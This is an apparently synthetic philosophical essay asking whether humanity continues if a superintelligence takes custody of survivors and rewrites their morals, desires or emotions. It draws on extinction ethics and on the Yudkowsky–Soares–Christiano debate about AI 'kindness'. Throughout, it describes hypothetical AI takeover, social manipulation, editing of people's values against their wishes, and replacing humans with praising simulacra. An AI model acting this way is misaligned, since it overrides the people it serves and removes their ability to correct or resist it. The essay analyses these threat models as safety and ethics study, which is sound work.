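# If an AI rewrites the values of the people who survive, does humanity continue?

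## Surviving people and a surviving humanity

Human extinction, in the everyday sense, means that the species *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever. A superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, might cause that by killing everyone. It might instead take control, leave people alive, and alter what they care about, want or can feel. Nobody would have died, but whether humanity would have survived depends on what people have in mind when they want "humanity" to survive.

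On one view, humanity is all living human beings. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, doubts that many people hold to this when pressed. They talk as if humanity were a whole that continues while its members come and go. She compares it to a forest, which outlasts every tree in it so long as new trees grow. Here, "humanity" means that continuing whole, which may be more than the set of living humans.

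The word "extinction" is just as ambiguous. Émile Torres, a philosopher who works on the ethics of human extinction, warns in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that two people can both oppose human extinction and want opposite things, because one means only our species and the other includes any worthy successor, even a machine. In the essay *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction is the permanent end of the species. Final extinction is the end of the species without successors. Normative extinction is when we have successors but they lack something we think they ought to have, such as consciousness.

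None of these types of extinction neatly fits rewritten survivors, meaning living humans whose moral values, desires or emotional capacities an AI has deliberately changed. The species goes on, so there has been no terminal or final extinction. Normative extinction comes closest, but Torres defines it for successors. Rewritten survivors are, at first, the same individuals who were alive before the change, so applying the term to them requires an argument. Their children fit the description of successors better.

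Whether humanity continues is a separate question from whether the survivors are well off. An AI that can alter desires can make people satisfied with whatever it gives them, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that humanity survived. Finneron-Burns notes that the good of humanity and the good of individual humans can conflict even in ordinary politics, since deep cuts in consumption might lengthen humanity's future but make the people now alive worse off.

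People disagree about how much it matters whether humanity continues, apart from the effects on anyone's welfare. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that the species dies out over 120 years. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes, so nothing about this case is bad if people made the choice freely. On a further-loss view, the outcome may still be terrible, because art, science or the only moral agents in the universe would be gone. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. Someone who shares it can still ask whether humanity survived the rewriting of its values, but will care about the answer only to the extent that they can learn from it what happened to particular people.

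### A million people in AI custody

Suppose that a million healthy people live in AI custody, meaning that an AI decides whether and how they live, and they cannot overrule it. They have human genomes, have kept their languages, memories and records, and can reason as well as ever. This population is a running example invented for this report, and none of the philosophers and psychologists below wrote about it.

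Each detail is meant to rule out a different worry. The number of survivors, a million, rules out the worry that too few people remain to rebuild the population. Finneron-Burns describes a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. She thinks humanity is then over, even though the species still exists. According to Torres, estimates of the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to last run from 150 to 40,000 people, and a million is 25 times the higher figure. The million also have memories and records, so they know where they come from. This distinguishes them from the people in a case that Finneron-Burns takes from Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017), in which human beings continue as separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that the previous one existed. Frick thinks that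 much of what we mean by humanity is lost in that case.

The AI has changed them in one of three ways.

In the *moral version*, the AI has replaced the survivors' moral concern. They used to object to cruelty and unfairness. They now react to a breach of the daily timetable as they once reacted to a beating, and they are indifferent to beatings.

In the *desire version*, the survivors still think cruelty is wrong, but they want different things. People who hoped to have children, travel or finish a book now want quiet days and the small tasks the AI gives them.

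In the *feeling version*, the AI has cut the survivors' capacity for grief, love and pain. They can say what funerals are for and attend them calmly.

Real minds can't be divided so neatly. Minding another person's pain is partly a moral attitude, partly a wish that it stop and partly a feeling, and a people without grief might in time stop thinking that deaths matter much. The three versions separate these by stipulation so that we can ask which of them matters to whether humanity continues.

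People in the custody of an AI they cannot overrule may already have lost something that matters to humanity, even if the AI never alters their minds. The fair comparison is therefore between the million people whose values it rewrites and another million in the same custody whose values it leaves alone. Custody accounts for whatever both groups lack, so only the difference between them comes from the rewriting.

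### Two senses of "the same"

Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, use two remarks to show that "same person" has two meanings in ordinary English. In the first, a friend comes back from a semester abroad so altered that people say she is not the same person they used to know. This remark concerns *qualitative identity*, which is likeness in character, because the friend has changed a great deal but is still one person. In the second, someone meets John on Tuesday and his identical twin Joe on Wednesday, and the twins' mother explains that the man on Wednesday was not the same person as the man on Tuesday. She is talking about *numerical identity*, which is being one and the same thing. Twins may be alike in almost every quality and still be two people.

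Qualitative identity comes in degrees. Two poodles have more of it than a poodle and a Great Dane, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*. The German bioethics centre DRZE points out in *Numerical identity* that numerical identity has no degrees, so anyone who speaks of a "more or less profound" change in a person's identity must be talking about something else.

Something changes only if it remains the same thing while its qualities differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) gives the example of a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another. If these were two different pans, nothing would have heated up. Similarly, saying that humanity has lost its compassion implies that humanity still exists. Saying that humanity has ended is a different and much stronger claim, but people who lament what an AI might do to us easily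 slide from one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* warns of the same slide with individuals. If a woman called Baffles loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character, we may ask whether she is still the person she was. That question assumes that she still exists, and whether she does is a separate question.

Aristotle distinguished changes that a thing survives, as a house survives a new coat of paint, from changes that destroy it, as when the house burns down. Some philosophers doubt that there is a principled way to draw this distinction. Still, much of the disagreement about rewritten survivors can be understood as a disagreement over whether humanity would survive the loss of moral concern or be destroyed by it.

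The individual people probably continue to exist after their values are rewritten. Philosophers have two main families of theory about what it takes for a person to go on existing. On brute-physical views, a person continues as long as the body or the organism does, and all million bodies are intact. On psychological-continuity views, a later person must inherit the earlier one's mental features, such as memories, beliefs, preferences and the capacity to reason. The million people have kept most of these, but supporters of such views disagree about which features have to carry over, and some might doubt that a person survives a thorough enough change of desires.

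If people survive having their values rewritten, it does not follow that humanity survives. If humanity is a whole in its own right, it may have its own conditions for continuing. We already accept that humanity can outlive its members. Everyone now alive will be dead in a century and a half, and nobody thinks that this alone would end humanity.

Most people can keep the two senses of "same" apart if asked in the right way. Schwenkler and colleagues told participants about Phineas, a railroad worker who survives an explosion that drives an iron spike into his head. In one version of the story he changes from kind to cruel, and in the other from cruel to kind. Participants then used a seven-point scale to side with Art, who thinks Phineas changed but is still the same person, or Bart, who thinks the original Phineas no longer exists. Higher numbers meant more agreement with Bart. Among the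 268 people in the final analysis, the average was 3.32 when Phineas turned cruel and 2.65 when he turned kind, so the direction of the change made a difference, although both averages fall on Art's side of the midpoint. The researchers also asked how many people the story described, leaving out Art, Bart and the doctors. Direction made no difference to this answer, with about 92 per cent answering one when Phineas turned cruel and 93 per cent when he turned kind.

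Joshua Knobe illustrates the point with an everyday example in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*. If the changed Phineas went to the bank to withdraw money, no clerk would think to tell him that the account belonged to somebody else.

De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, agree that identity must be distinguished from similarity, but they argue that dissimilarity alone cannot explain how people judge someone whose moral character has changed. The counting result is evidence against taking those judgments literally, at least for Phineas. It is less help with humanity. We can count people, which is how we notice that we don't literally mean it when we call the friend from abroad "a different person". But as Finneron-Burns observes, the number of humans can change while the number of humanities cannot increase, at least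 if the word means human beings collectively. In that sense, there is one humanity both before and after the rewriting, whatever the AI has done.

### The same, worth preserving, wronged

Three questions about the million need separate answers. Is it the same humanity? Is it still worth preserving? Was it wronged?

Small cases show that whether the same person survives is a separate question from whether anyone was wronged or anything valuable was lost. A doctor secretly gives a violent man a drug that makes him gentle. He is the same man, and most people would think his new character better, but the doctor has wronged him. A woman thinks for years about her grief, understands what she would be giving up, and has a surgeon remove her capacity for it. She is the same woman and nobody has wronged her, yet her friends may feel that something precious is gone. Suppose instead that someone is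 about to die and a perfect duplicate will take their place. The duplicate is not that person, but philosophers disagree about whether everything worth having would carry on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Derek Parfit among those who argue that identity is not what matters in survival, and Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks among those who argue that it is important.

Whether something is worth preserving depends partly on its *final value*, the value it has for its own sake, apart from its use or benefit to anyone. Frick explores the view that humanity has final value and that the fitting response is to sustain it into the future. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that a thing's final value can depend on its relations to other things. For example, a grandmother's ring may be worth keeping when an exact copy is not.

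If they are right, two populations could have all the same inner traits and still differ in final value because of how each acquired those traits.

Whether the rewriting is wrong is a question for another branch of ethics. Andreas Mogensen of Oxford, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), asks only which outcomes are better than others and sets aside what anyone is obliged to do. What is best and what is obligatory can differ. Torres cites contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns has argued that on this theory even extinction would not be wrong if it came about without any involuntary harm to the interests of people now alive. By the same reasoning, a contractualist could condemn the rewriting on behalf of each of the million, because the AI imposed it on them,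 without deciding whether humanity survived. The rewriting would still be wrong if the survivors later approved of it, and in the desire version the AI may have given them that approval.

### How the cases differ

The million survivors are an extreme case. Brain injuries, drugs, illness, schooling and persuasion also change what people value, and values shift from one generation to the next. These cases differ in what changes, in which direction, who causes it, who consents to it, how fast it happens, and whether anyone can undo it.

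The three versions already vary *what* changes. The Phineas study is a reason to also watch closely the *direction* of the change, meaning whether it is for the better or the worse. People who learn that a man has turned cruel are readier to say that he is gone than people who learn that he has turned kind, though both groups still count one man. Anyone judging the million should check whether they would say the same if the AI had made everyone more generous. If not, they may be objecting to bad values rather than to a break in humanity's existence.

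Who makes the change, and with whose consent, matters most obviously for whether someone did wrong, since an iron spike wrongs nobody. It may matter for the other questions too. Mogensen suggests that people who care mainly about the quality of the values that govern the future should not mind if our descendants become very unlike us, provided they "become alien for the right reasons". Such people might count our descendants as human only if we could ratify the steps that lead from us to them, especially the changes in values. By that standard, a population that argued its way to new values could be human while an exact double that an AI had rewritten overnight was not. But consent is hard to establish when the other party is a superintelligence. Torres's childless world looks harmless on an equivalence view if the AI relied on good arguments, yet Torres also gives the AI a "superpower" of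 social manipulation, and the people it persuaded might be unable to tell which it had used.

The speed of a change affects how much chance people have to notice and resist it. When values change over several generations, parents can object to what their children are becoming, and the children can answer back or change course. An overnight rewrite leaves no time for this. But a slow change is not necessarily safe, because an AI could make each step too small for anyone to object to.

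It also matters whether anyone can undo the change. Extinction of the species, as Torres defines it, is permanent, but a rewriting of values need not be. The million still have their old books and letters, and in the moral version they could read, with some puzzlement, about why their grandparents abolished torture. If the AI could restore their old values, one might say that humanity had only been interrupted, or that it had been there all along in a damaged state. But the million cannot overrule the AI, and they may no longer want their old values, so they might never ask for them back even if they had every record needed to restore them.

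## An AI that keeps people but edits them

An AI indifferent to people would have no lasting reason to keep a million of them alive, and even less reason to change their values, so the AI in the example must care about humans in some way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, think this shouldn't reassure us. They explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

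### One preference among many

Some people hope that an AI trained on human writing might come to care slightly about free people getting what they want, because that idea appears often in what we write. This might be only one preference among millions or billions, but even a billionth of the universe's resources would keep everyone in comfort, so a slight preference could be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs pick up preferences this way, but they grant it for the sake of argument and think the hope fails anyway.

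The hopeful picture fails, in their view, because preferences interact. It assumes the AI would set aside a billionth of its resources for people and ignore its other aims when using that share. But an agent with many preferences looks for arrangements that serve several of them at once. Suppose it wants humans to exist and would also like them to be quieter and more predictable. It would then prefer quiet, predictable humans to the existing ones, and they may take no more resources to keep. A tiny preference for keeping humans could be enough to save their lives, while the AI's other preferences determine what sort of humans they become.

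Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that keeps people but edits them to humans who want to preserve nature. Many of us want to preserve nature, but few of us would preserve all of it if we had the technology to choose. We might remove the mosquitoes that kill children. We might also remove the larvae that chew tunnels through living flesh, or alter them to give their hosts an anaesthetic. Our wish to preserve nature is sincere, but we also care about suffering, and this changes what we would preserve. They think an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change some things about us too.

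Liking a kind of thing doesn't even guarantee that the original survives. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, another part of the supplement, points out that the number of horses fell by more than 80 per cent after a peak around 1910, and that many of the rest survived because people were fond of them. If someone had invented artificial horses that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride, even fewer real ones would be left.

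One weakness of the comparison with nature is that people, unlike mosquitoes, can object to being edited. An AI that cared about their objections would have a reason to stop that no conservationist has with mosquito larvae. So the argument depends on how likely an AI is to care, a question Soares had already debated two years before the book.

### Cows and cow-shaped objects

The debate took place in the comments under Soares's forum post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). A year later, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprinted much of it because the person who compiled it thought the matter was unresolved.

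Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, began by objecting to the idea that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. He wrote that people care a little about what weaker creatures want. For example, he thought we care slightly about actual cows getting what they want, and try not to do things to them that they would find perverse if they understood. He distinguished this from enjoying the look of cows, since "some highly optimized cow-shaped objects" might please us more.

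Christiano called this kindness and measured it by the share of its resources that an agent would use to help whatever weak agents happen to exist. He put the human share above a millionth. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to him about 90 per cent sure that an AI's share would be below a trillionth. He found this overconfident, because humans, the only smart minds we have observed, are at least a million times kinder than that. Yudkowsky had explained human kindness by some ten accidents of our history, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of using empathy to predict one another. Christiano argued that if kindness has ten separate sources, it is probably not hard to come by, and that AIs have sources of their own, since developers train them to imitate people and to appear kind. He conceded that evolution mostly shaped us before we were clever, whereas developers go on training an AI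 as it becomes clever, and that if kindness is a handicap in training, enough training will remove it.

Soares renamed the trait *pseudokindness*, because he thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations. He agreed that people might well enjoy their future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But there are many other ways to satisfy preferences. An AI might grant every wish, leaving only the most careful people alive and well. An AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences might not let the baby grow up.

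He also doubted that humans are pseudokind, because he thought our goodwill towards weaker creatures comes mixed with a wish to influence what they become. He might pay five dollars to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same money could do that in a way that also led them to learn the meaning of friendship. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it about friendship rather than fulfil its desires or leave it alone.

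Christiano replied that when ordinary people discover that a creature hates their help, they will try to help it differently. They can ask the creature what it wants without a theory of what it would want under ideal conditions, and trying to respect someone's preferences usually involves some regard for their autonomy. Soares answered that he was more worried about help that people would accept than help they would hate. Creatures whose preferences are not very consistent could endorse each step of a process and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

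Oliver Habryka expected that if an AI did extend consideration to something human-like, it would have in mind an exaggerated ideal of a human, a "superstimuli-human", much as a sweet is an exaggerated version of a fruit. He speculated that for an AI that learned from text, the ideal might be a mind far better than ours at producing internet text. Habryka thought that he would consider few such creatures human, though the AI might. Another commenter objected that an AI with any kindness would foresee a horrifying result and avoid it. Habryka replied that the result would horrify him but not the AI.

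### Wanting humans, wanting them happy, and doing as they wish

Most of the dispute between the two sides is about what an AI would care about, though they often seem to be arguing about how much it would care. An AI might want humans to exist, want them to be happy, or respect the wishes of the humans who already exist. Each attitude would lead it to treat the million people in custody differently.

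An AI that merely wants there to be humans has no objection to any of the three versions. The people who now care only about the timetable, those who want quiet days and those who attend funerals calmly are all still human. The AI can choose among them on other grounds, such as which are least trouble. It need not even keep the same people, since a million new ones would do as well. *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast of a race to build superintelligence, shows how loosely such a preference can be satisfied. In one of its two endings, the AI kills everyone and stores scans of their brains. It later makes human-like creatures who sit in office-like surroundings, excitedly approving of everything it does. They are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". An AI with vague enough preferences might be as pleased with these creatures as with rewritten survivors, even though the people they resemble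 are dead.

An AI that wants humans to be happy has a reason to edit them. It would favour the desire version, because making people want quiet days is easier than giving them what they used to want. Removing grief and pain would also look like an improvement, although an AI that valued joy as well as the absence of suffering would hesitate to remove love. The AI would have the least reason to choose the moral version, because making onlookers indifferent to a beating would spare them some distress but wouldn't reduce the victim's pain.

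An AI could also want humans to be happy without wanting there to be any. One commenter on Soares's post wishes chickens well and would spend a large fraction of their own resources to end factory farming, yet "would not bat an eyelid" at a future with no chickens. An AI that felt this way about people could keep the million survivors very comfortable and still let them die out.

Only an AI that respects people's wishes has a reason to leave their values alone. An AI with either of the other two attitudes wants to end up with people of a certain kind, and rewritten people can be of that kind. Respect applies to the wishes people have before any change. If the AI had asked the million beforehand, nearly all of them would have refused to give up their horror of cruelty, their plans or their capacity for love. Respect doesn't rule out every rewriting, since the woman who chose to lose her grief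 could still have her operation.

The phrase "people getting what they want" blurs this distinction. An AI that only tries to satisfy as many wishes as possible can do so by changing the wishes, and by that measure the desire version is close to a perfect success. To protect anyone, the AI has to act on the wishes they already have. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer makes a similar distinction in a chapter about imaginary humans who serve ants. The humans could look after the ants according to a human idea of what is good for them, or do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, and he reserves the word "alignment" for the latter. But he doesn't think plain obedience is enough. In one of his stories, the humans never develop a theory of infectious disease, and when a serious disease strikes they don't know what to do. Serving someone well on their own terms may require knowing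 much more than they do, which again leaves room for the AI's own judgement.

An AI could respect people's wishes without caring about humanity. If it respected everyone's decision in Torres's childless world, it would let humanity end. The million would have no protection if the AI stopped caring. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a related objection to hopes for a benevolent superintelligence: "The pets of kind owners are still pets". On his view, something is wrong with AI custody even for the million whose values the AI leaves alone.

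### Once the wishes have changed

Suppose one AI has rewritten the million, and another, which respects people's wishes, then takes custody of them. It asks the people in the desire version whether they would like their old ambitions back, and they say no. Respect for people's wishes would have forbidden the rewriting, but if the second AI respects what these people now want, it must leave the rewriting in place and perhaps defend it against anyone who tries to undo it.

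The new AI could instead follow people's former wishes. It would then be altering living people against their will, which is what made the original rewriting objectionable. Whether the former wishes should take priority depends partly on whether it matters how people came by their current ones.

Or it could ask what the million would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky calls a version of this idea coherent extrapolated volition, and Soares had it in mind when he spoke of help that people accept one step at a time. They think someone could in principle build an AI that pursues what humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser, though not with today's methods. But the answer may depend on where the reasoning starts, and Soares specified the creatures' wishes "as extrapolated at the beginning". If the AI starts from the million after the rewriting,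 the answer may differ among the three versions. In the feeling version, people still think cruelty is wrong and can read what their grandparents wrote about love, so they might conclude that they have lost something and ask for it back. In the moral version, they can follow every argument against torture, but if nothing in them responds to another person's pain, more reading may not help unless reason alone can lead people to morality, as some philosophers believe.

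Gradual rewriting creates a similar difficulty even if the custodian never changes. An AI that took each small step only with the million's agreement could lead them all the way to the desire version without ever going against their wishes at the time. It could prevent this by checking every step against the wishes they started with, but then nobody could ever properly change their mind. Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways an AI's concern for us might go wrong. In one, it governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. In another, it lets people grow but steers their growth to suit its own strange tastes.

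Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the debate, suggested that an AI should start from strict non-intervention, giving people some resources and leaving them alone. It would then work out which outside influences could reach them without corrupting them. He thought that talk of satisfying preferences invites interference, and that people need acceptable options without manipulation. This would let the million change their own minds. But the AI would have to tell which influences are corrupting, and the proposal doesn't cover how to help people whom another AI has already corrupted.

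Children are a harder case because they have no wishes about their values until somebody has begun to form those values. Their parents' wishes can protect them for a while. But *Are we the Wolves now?* (2025), a forum post about AI-controlled breeding, describes how an AI might encourage matches between people whose traits it prefers, much as people bred dogs from wolves. The descendants might suffer less than we do and have no complaints. The AI would not have rewritten anybody, and it might have respected the wishes of everyone alive at each stage. Respecting existing wishes therefore protects the survivors more than it protects humanity as a continuing whole.

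### How likely are edited survivors?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI will not care about us even a little, and they offer a world of edited humans only as one way a little concern could go wrong. In the comments on an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he said that building an optimised facsimile of humanity would not count as sparing us. The exchange with Christiano then moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing people and warp them. He put the chance of this at no less than one in a thousand, without giving a more exact figure.

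Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. He did not assume that the survivors would be left in peace, and found it "totally plausible" that an AI would care about what happens to humans in a way that conflicts with what they want.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also took part in the 2023 debate, gave more detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of their eventual resources, so even slight concern for people could save many lives. He thinks such concern is about 85 per cent likely, but he doesn't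 expect it to restrain an AI that actively wants to alter people.

He considers that kind of motive unlikely. He gives about an 8 per cent chance that AIs cause many fatalities because they want to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing, and rewriting would account for only part of this. He thinks an AI might pick up odd preferences about humans in training, but on reflection it would probably come to care about something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. Habryka had feared much the same process, because an AI that loses interest in editing these particular people may also lose interest in keeping them.

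A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AIs would care even a little about humans. If some goal about humans did survive training, this reader expected the AI to satisfy it with crude simulated humans who constantly praise its work. John Clark Levin (2026) expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because people would fight back rather than let an industrial expansion kill them as a side effect. If relatively few people died, billions would remain for an AI that wanted to edit them.

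Sceptics doubt that an AI would get this far. A Lawfare reviewer calls the 2025 book's central thesis unproven, and thinks the risk of extinction depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These doubts also apply to an AI that edits survivors, since it would have to defeat humanity first.

These estimates are hard to compare because people count survivors differently. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI has changed them into extremely different people without their informed consent, for instance by giving them wildly different preferences that lead them to live very differently. The desire version fits this description. If the AI rewrote everyone within 300 years of taking over, he would count this as human extinction, even though a million people would still be alive and have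 their old memories and names.

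## A virus that takes away reason

Greenblatt arrives at extinction by counting each heavily altered person as dead. Finneron-Burns describes something close to extinction in which nobody dies. In her Stupid Virus case, an infection spreads across the Earth and removes everyone's ability to reason. The victims are still *Homo sapiens*, so the species survives, but nobody has complex language any more, and nobody can make art, music or scientific discoveries.

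The loss could also have other causes. People might depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. She also borrows two possibilities from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about threats to humanity's long-term future. Civilisation might collapse and never fully recover, or evolution might favour a large but unintelligent population.

After the virus, she writes, "Humans continue, but humanity does not". Anyone who agrees, she argues, must think that humanity is more than the existence of human bodies and includes at least some of what humans can do and have done. She finds support in a group of people Derek Parfit described in 1984, who see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They think extinction would be terrible because it would prevent the highest achievements, which lie in future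 centuries. The virus would prevent these too, so they shouldn't prefer it to extinction.

She ends by defining humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. The virus takes away reason and most of culture. She includes flourishing because of a case she calls Hell on Earth, in which everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. She includes bodies to exclude machines, even conscious ones that can do everything humans can. She admits that this restriction needs a defence, and suggests one that draws on Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos which species reasons and makes music, but it can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

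This definition describes humanity as a whole and doesn't settle who counts as a human being. A newborn baby can't reason either, and is as human as anyone. The virus's victims could still suffer, and Mogensen notes that many philosophers think a capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience is enough to make a being's interests matter in their own right. Someone could believe that humanity had ended and still owe every victim food, shelter and kindness.

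### The same virus with a different target

The million people in AI custody reason as well as ever, so her verdict on the virus doesn't apply to them. She doesn't discuss a virus that spares reason but removes people's moral concern, their old desires, or their capacity for grief, love and pain, so any verdict on such a virus is an inference from her definition.

Humanity would probably survive the loss of moral concern. Someone indifferent to beatings can still compose music or run a laboratory. But Parfit's people count moral progress among the great achievements, and a population that no longer minds cruelty has stopped making any. Beatings also hurt just as much when nobody objects to them. If the AI let people beat one another freely, their lives might come to resemble Hell on Earth, but if it kept order they could flourish. Whether humanity continued might then depend on how well the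 AI policed them.

The virus takes away both the ability to achieve things and the achievements themselves, while the desire version leaves the ability intact. People who want only quiet days could still write a symphony or test a theory, but they don't. When Finneron-Burns explains why humanity is over once only a handful of people remain, she mentions that they would probably lack the *ability* to continue scientific or cultural progress. The million have that ability. But she also speaks of accomplishment, and if nobody adds to a culture, it will in time consist only of old recordings. It is just as hard to judge whether these people flourish, because they flourish as few humans ever have if that means getting what one wants, but hardly at all if it means doing something worthwhile with one's abilities.

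The version of the virus that takes away feeling damages flourishing most directly, because she counts social relationships as part of it. She also treats emotions as part of a flourishing life when she imagines conscious machines. She seems to think that flourishing doesn't require physical pain, since she lists its absence among the advantages these machines might have over us. By her definition, then, losing love matters more than losing pain, and a million people who cannot love one another may no longer count as humanity.

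### Minds that moral reasons can move

Frick, who holds that humanity has final value, gives morality a larger role. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he lists what is special about us: complex language and rational thought, "sensitivity to moral reasons", the ability to produce and appreciate art, music and scientific knowledge, a sense of history, "and so on". The virus would remove almost everything on this list. The moral version would remove only sensitivity to moral reasons, so a population could satisfy Finneron-Burns's definition and still lack something that Frick values in humanity for its own sake.

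How much it lacks depends on what the AI did. Bad values alone don't show that people are insensitive to moral reasons. The philosopher Jonathan Knutzen points out in *Unfinished Business* (2023) that people began to abolish legally entrenched hierarchies barely 200 years ago, and nobody thinks that humanity began then. Some people in slaveholding societies could be persuaded by moral arguments, and in time many were. Suppose the AI attached the million's sense of right and wrong to the timetable but left them able to question it. Somebody might one day ask why a late dinner is worse than a broken arm, and others might see the point. They would be badly mistaken but still sensitive to moral reasons. If the AI had instead removed whatever makes another person's pain count as a reason for them at all, they could repeat the argument word for word without being persuaded by it.

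A list like Frick's leaves open how much each item contributes, and some philosophers would put nearly all the weight on morality. Torres describes an "argument from cosmic significance", according to which our extinction would be bad because it would remove the only moral agents that will ever exist. Hans Jonas held a similar view and called human beings "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". On these views, the moral version is about as great a loss as everyone's death, at least if the AI is not a moral agent itself.

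The philosopher Toby Ord makes the cosmic argument in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons and moral argument, and he asks readers to include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. His definition doesn't exclude humans who lose their moral sense, so taken literally it still covers the million in the moral version, although they have lost what made humanity matter to him. It would also cover their AI custodian if it responded to moral reasons, though an AI that responded to them well would presumably not have rewritten anybody. The people in the desire and feeling versions still think cruelty is wrong, so most of Ord's grounds for caring about humanity apply to them.

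Knutzen would probably be less troubled by the moral version than by the desire version, at least as a question about why humanity should continue. He separates moral goods, such as fairness and the absence of exploitation, from nonmoral goods that make life worth living, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty. He thinks we have moral reasons to make institutions just *if* humanity continues, but that these are not reasons for it to continue. Feeding everyone may be more important than launching another space probe, but finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to want more generations, while preventing hunger is not.

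Knutzen develops Jonathan Bennett's idea that it would be a shame for humanity to end with important business unfinished. Knutzen's main example is science. The million in the desire version have the minds and the records to continue that business but don't want to. In the moral version they could continue it indefinitely. But friendship is one of Knutzen's nonmoral goods, and it is hard to see how two people could be friends if neither minded the other being beaten.

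### Earth-originating intelligent life

Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The virus would presumably end humanity in this sense, but the million satisfy the definition in all three versions, and so does the AI that holds them. Torres combines this definition with a minimal definition of extinction, under which humanity is extinct if something of the type "humanity" existed at one time and nothing of that type exists at a later time. An AI could then kill every person on Earth without causing human extinction, because the AI is intelligent and comes from Earth.

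Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the word "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status. This definition is narrower, but it also covers the million, whatever the AI has done to their values. Moral status concerns what others owe someone, and a person can have it without being a moral agent, as babies do.

*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) quotes Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life and also those that would leave it in existence but "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Rewriting the survivors' values might well curtail that potential, but this depends on what the potential is for. Bostrom also speaks of "desirable future potential", and *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that this phrase is open to interpretation.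 Critics think that Bostrom's picture of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism, the movement to transform human beings through technology, and that most people now alive would be unlikely to share that picture. If a desirable future means scientific discovery and settlements in space, survivors who are indifferent to cruelty might still achieve it, but survivors who want only quiet days would not.

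*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classifies outcomes by whether humans survive biologically, enough civilisational capacity remains, and people have meaningful agency. Of these, the virus leaves only biological survival. The million in the AI's custody lost their say over the collective future when it took control, before it changed their values, so on this measure they are no worse off than another million whose values it left unchanged. The paper treats biological extinction as the end of humanity's prospects, but says that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would need to define continuity.

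### What people hope will carry on

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2018) argues that some of our strongest reasons for wanting human generations to continue come from our existing attachments rather than from a duty to promote the good. Valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last, and much of what we value will last only if people do. In a passage that Torres quotes, he lists things that would disappear with us, including beautiful singing, intimate friendship, warm family celebrations, hilarious jokes, "gestures of kindness" and "displays of solidarity".

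Each rewriting removes a different part of this list. In the moral version, the singing and the jokes could survive, but kindness and solidarity would disappear or survive only as habits. In the feeling version, people might still gather for family celebrations, but without warmth. The desire version is the least predictable, because people would sing and dance only if the AI had left them wanting to.

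Scheffler's best-known thought experiment suggests a way to test how much these losses matter. He asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks this knowledge would weaken our interest in much of what we do. He concludes, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, that in a specific sense the survival of the human race matters more to us than our own, because the prospect of its imminent disappearance would be a greater threat than the prospect of our own death to our ability to treat other things as mattering.

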